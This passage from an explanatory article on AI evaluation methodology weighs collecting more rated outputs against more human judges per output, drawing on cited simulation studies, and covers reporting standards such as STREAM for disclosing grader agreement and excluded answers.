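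Even so, 17.7% of the remaining answers had a variance above 1, which the researchers attribute to real differences of interpretation. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the answers averaged only 2.7 ratings each. When an answer has two ratings, a two-point gap puts the variance above 1, and one person's mistake could cause that gap.

### More outputs or more judges?

A team with a fixed budget can collect one verdict on each of many outputs or many verdicts on a few. The better choice depends on what the team wants to measure. Suppose 80% of people would pass each of half the coin sounds, and 20% would pass each of the rest. A developer can afford 300 verdicts, each from a different person. The table gives typical errors (one standard error) in percentage points:

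| Judges per sound | Sounds | Error in the average pass rate | Error in the share of people who would pass a particular sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.9 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 3.8 | 23 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.9 | 13 |
| 30 | 10 | 9.8 | 7 |

One judge per sound is best for estimating the average pass rate, because every verdict then covers a new sound. Even three judges give only a crude estimate of how opinion splits on a particular sound. Two judges for each of many sounds are enough if the developer only wants to know how much people disagree on average.

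*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a much larger simulation by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The full paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used real datasets in which several people had labelled each item, for example as toxic or not, to estimate how the split of opinion varies from item to item.

They then simulated labels from people and two AI models. Model A's labels followed the same split of opinion as people's, while random noise distorted model B's, so A was better by design. The researchers tested how reliably different numbers of items and raters showed that A was better, using totals of 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 raters per item.

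The table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference at one level of noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that budget:

| Dataset | Comparing only the most common label | Comparing the full split of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater | 1,000 labels, 120 raters |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater | 500 labels, 80 raters |
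| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters | 1,000 labels, 140 raters |

When only the majority verdict mattered, adding items generally helped more than adding raters. For a coin sound that 80% of people would pass, one judge gives the majority verdict 80% of the time, and taking the majority of three judges raises this only to 90%. With the same total number of judgments, using three judges per sound lets the developer test only a third as many sounds. An exception was a jobs dataset with 12 possible labels, where the most common label was harder to identify and 100 raters per item worked best.

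Korn and Welty conclude that researchers often need more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five, to capture the full range of opinion. They add that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough.

At 120 labels per comment, that budget of 1,000 labels covers only about eight comments. Eight were enough in the simulation because the same kind of noise affected model B on every item. But a real AI system may be good at logos and bad at floor plans, and eight projects couldn't show that. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or collect new data to check their results.

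Other studies of this trade-off seem to conflict, but they measured different things. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons between two models more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested how often repeated studies rank systems in the same order, and found that one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings per document on half as many documents.

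All these calculations understate the error if the same few people judge everything. If Ana is strict, she is strict with every sound, and judging more sounds won't cancel that out. If judges' personal pass rates typically differ from the average by ten percentage points, a panel of three will typically be off by about six points, however many outputs it judges.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking who gave each rating. In the data on toxic comments, the same group of people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation reflected this grouping, the number of ratings needed at least doubled, and for some measures it rose from 500 to 2,500.

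Adding outputs can also take far more work than adding verdicts. A new Remote Labor Index project needs a professional's finished work, while another verdict takes about 11 minutes. Collecting ten verdicts on all 240 projects would take 456 hours for each AI system, but ten on a random 24 would take 46 hours and show reasonably well how opinion divides on those projects.

### What a report should disclose

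Readers can weigh a disagreement only if they know who judged the outputs and how. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. Four of them bear directly on human grading of open-ended answers:

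| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading criteria | how the developers wrote them and who did so | any quality checks, and how the developers handled questions with ambiguous answers |
| Graders | qualifications and affiliations | number, recruitment and any training |
| Grading process | instructions, and whether grading was blind | graders per item, and how they resolved disagreements |
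| Agreement | whether it was high | a suitable statistic, such as kappa or alpha |

McCaslin and colleagues also write a sample entry for each criterion. In one entry, three graders mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Their scores differ on 23% of questions. They discuss each of these questions for 15 minutes and exclude it if they still disagree, which removes 7% of the responses.

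With those numbers, a reader can see that the final scores leave out the most disputed answers. This may be reasonable if the excluded questions were faulty. But if competent experts disagreed, the exclusions hide that disagreement and make the results look more clear-cut than the full set would.

The standard covers only how well a test is reported, so a badly designed test can still get full marks. It also accepts a rank correlation as a measure of agreement, although one grader could be much stricter than another without lowering the correlation.

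The criteria for human grading don't require individual verdicts. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit identifiers showing which ratings came from the same person. If benchmarks included every verdict with an anonymous code for each judge, outsiders could calculate any agreement measure and check whether disagreements were linked to particular judges. Jafari and colleagues released their psychiatrists' ratings and recommend that developers also disclose which expert perspectives informed a system.
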